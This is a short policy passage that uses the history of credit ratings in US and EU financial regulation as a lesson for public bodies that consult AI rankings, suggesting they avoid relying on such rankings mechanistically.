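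Credit ratings show the risk of relying on outside rankings in regulation. For decades US regulators wrote ratings into their rules on what banks and funds could hold, so a downgrade could force investors to sell. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered agencies to remove those references. The EU now requires financial firms to make their own assessments and forbids them to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. Public bodies that consult AI rankings could adopt the same rule for themselves without new legislation.
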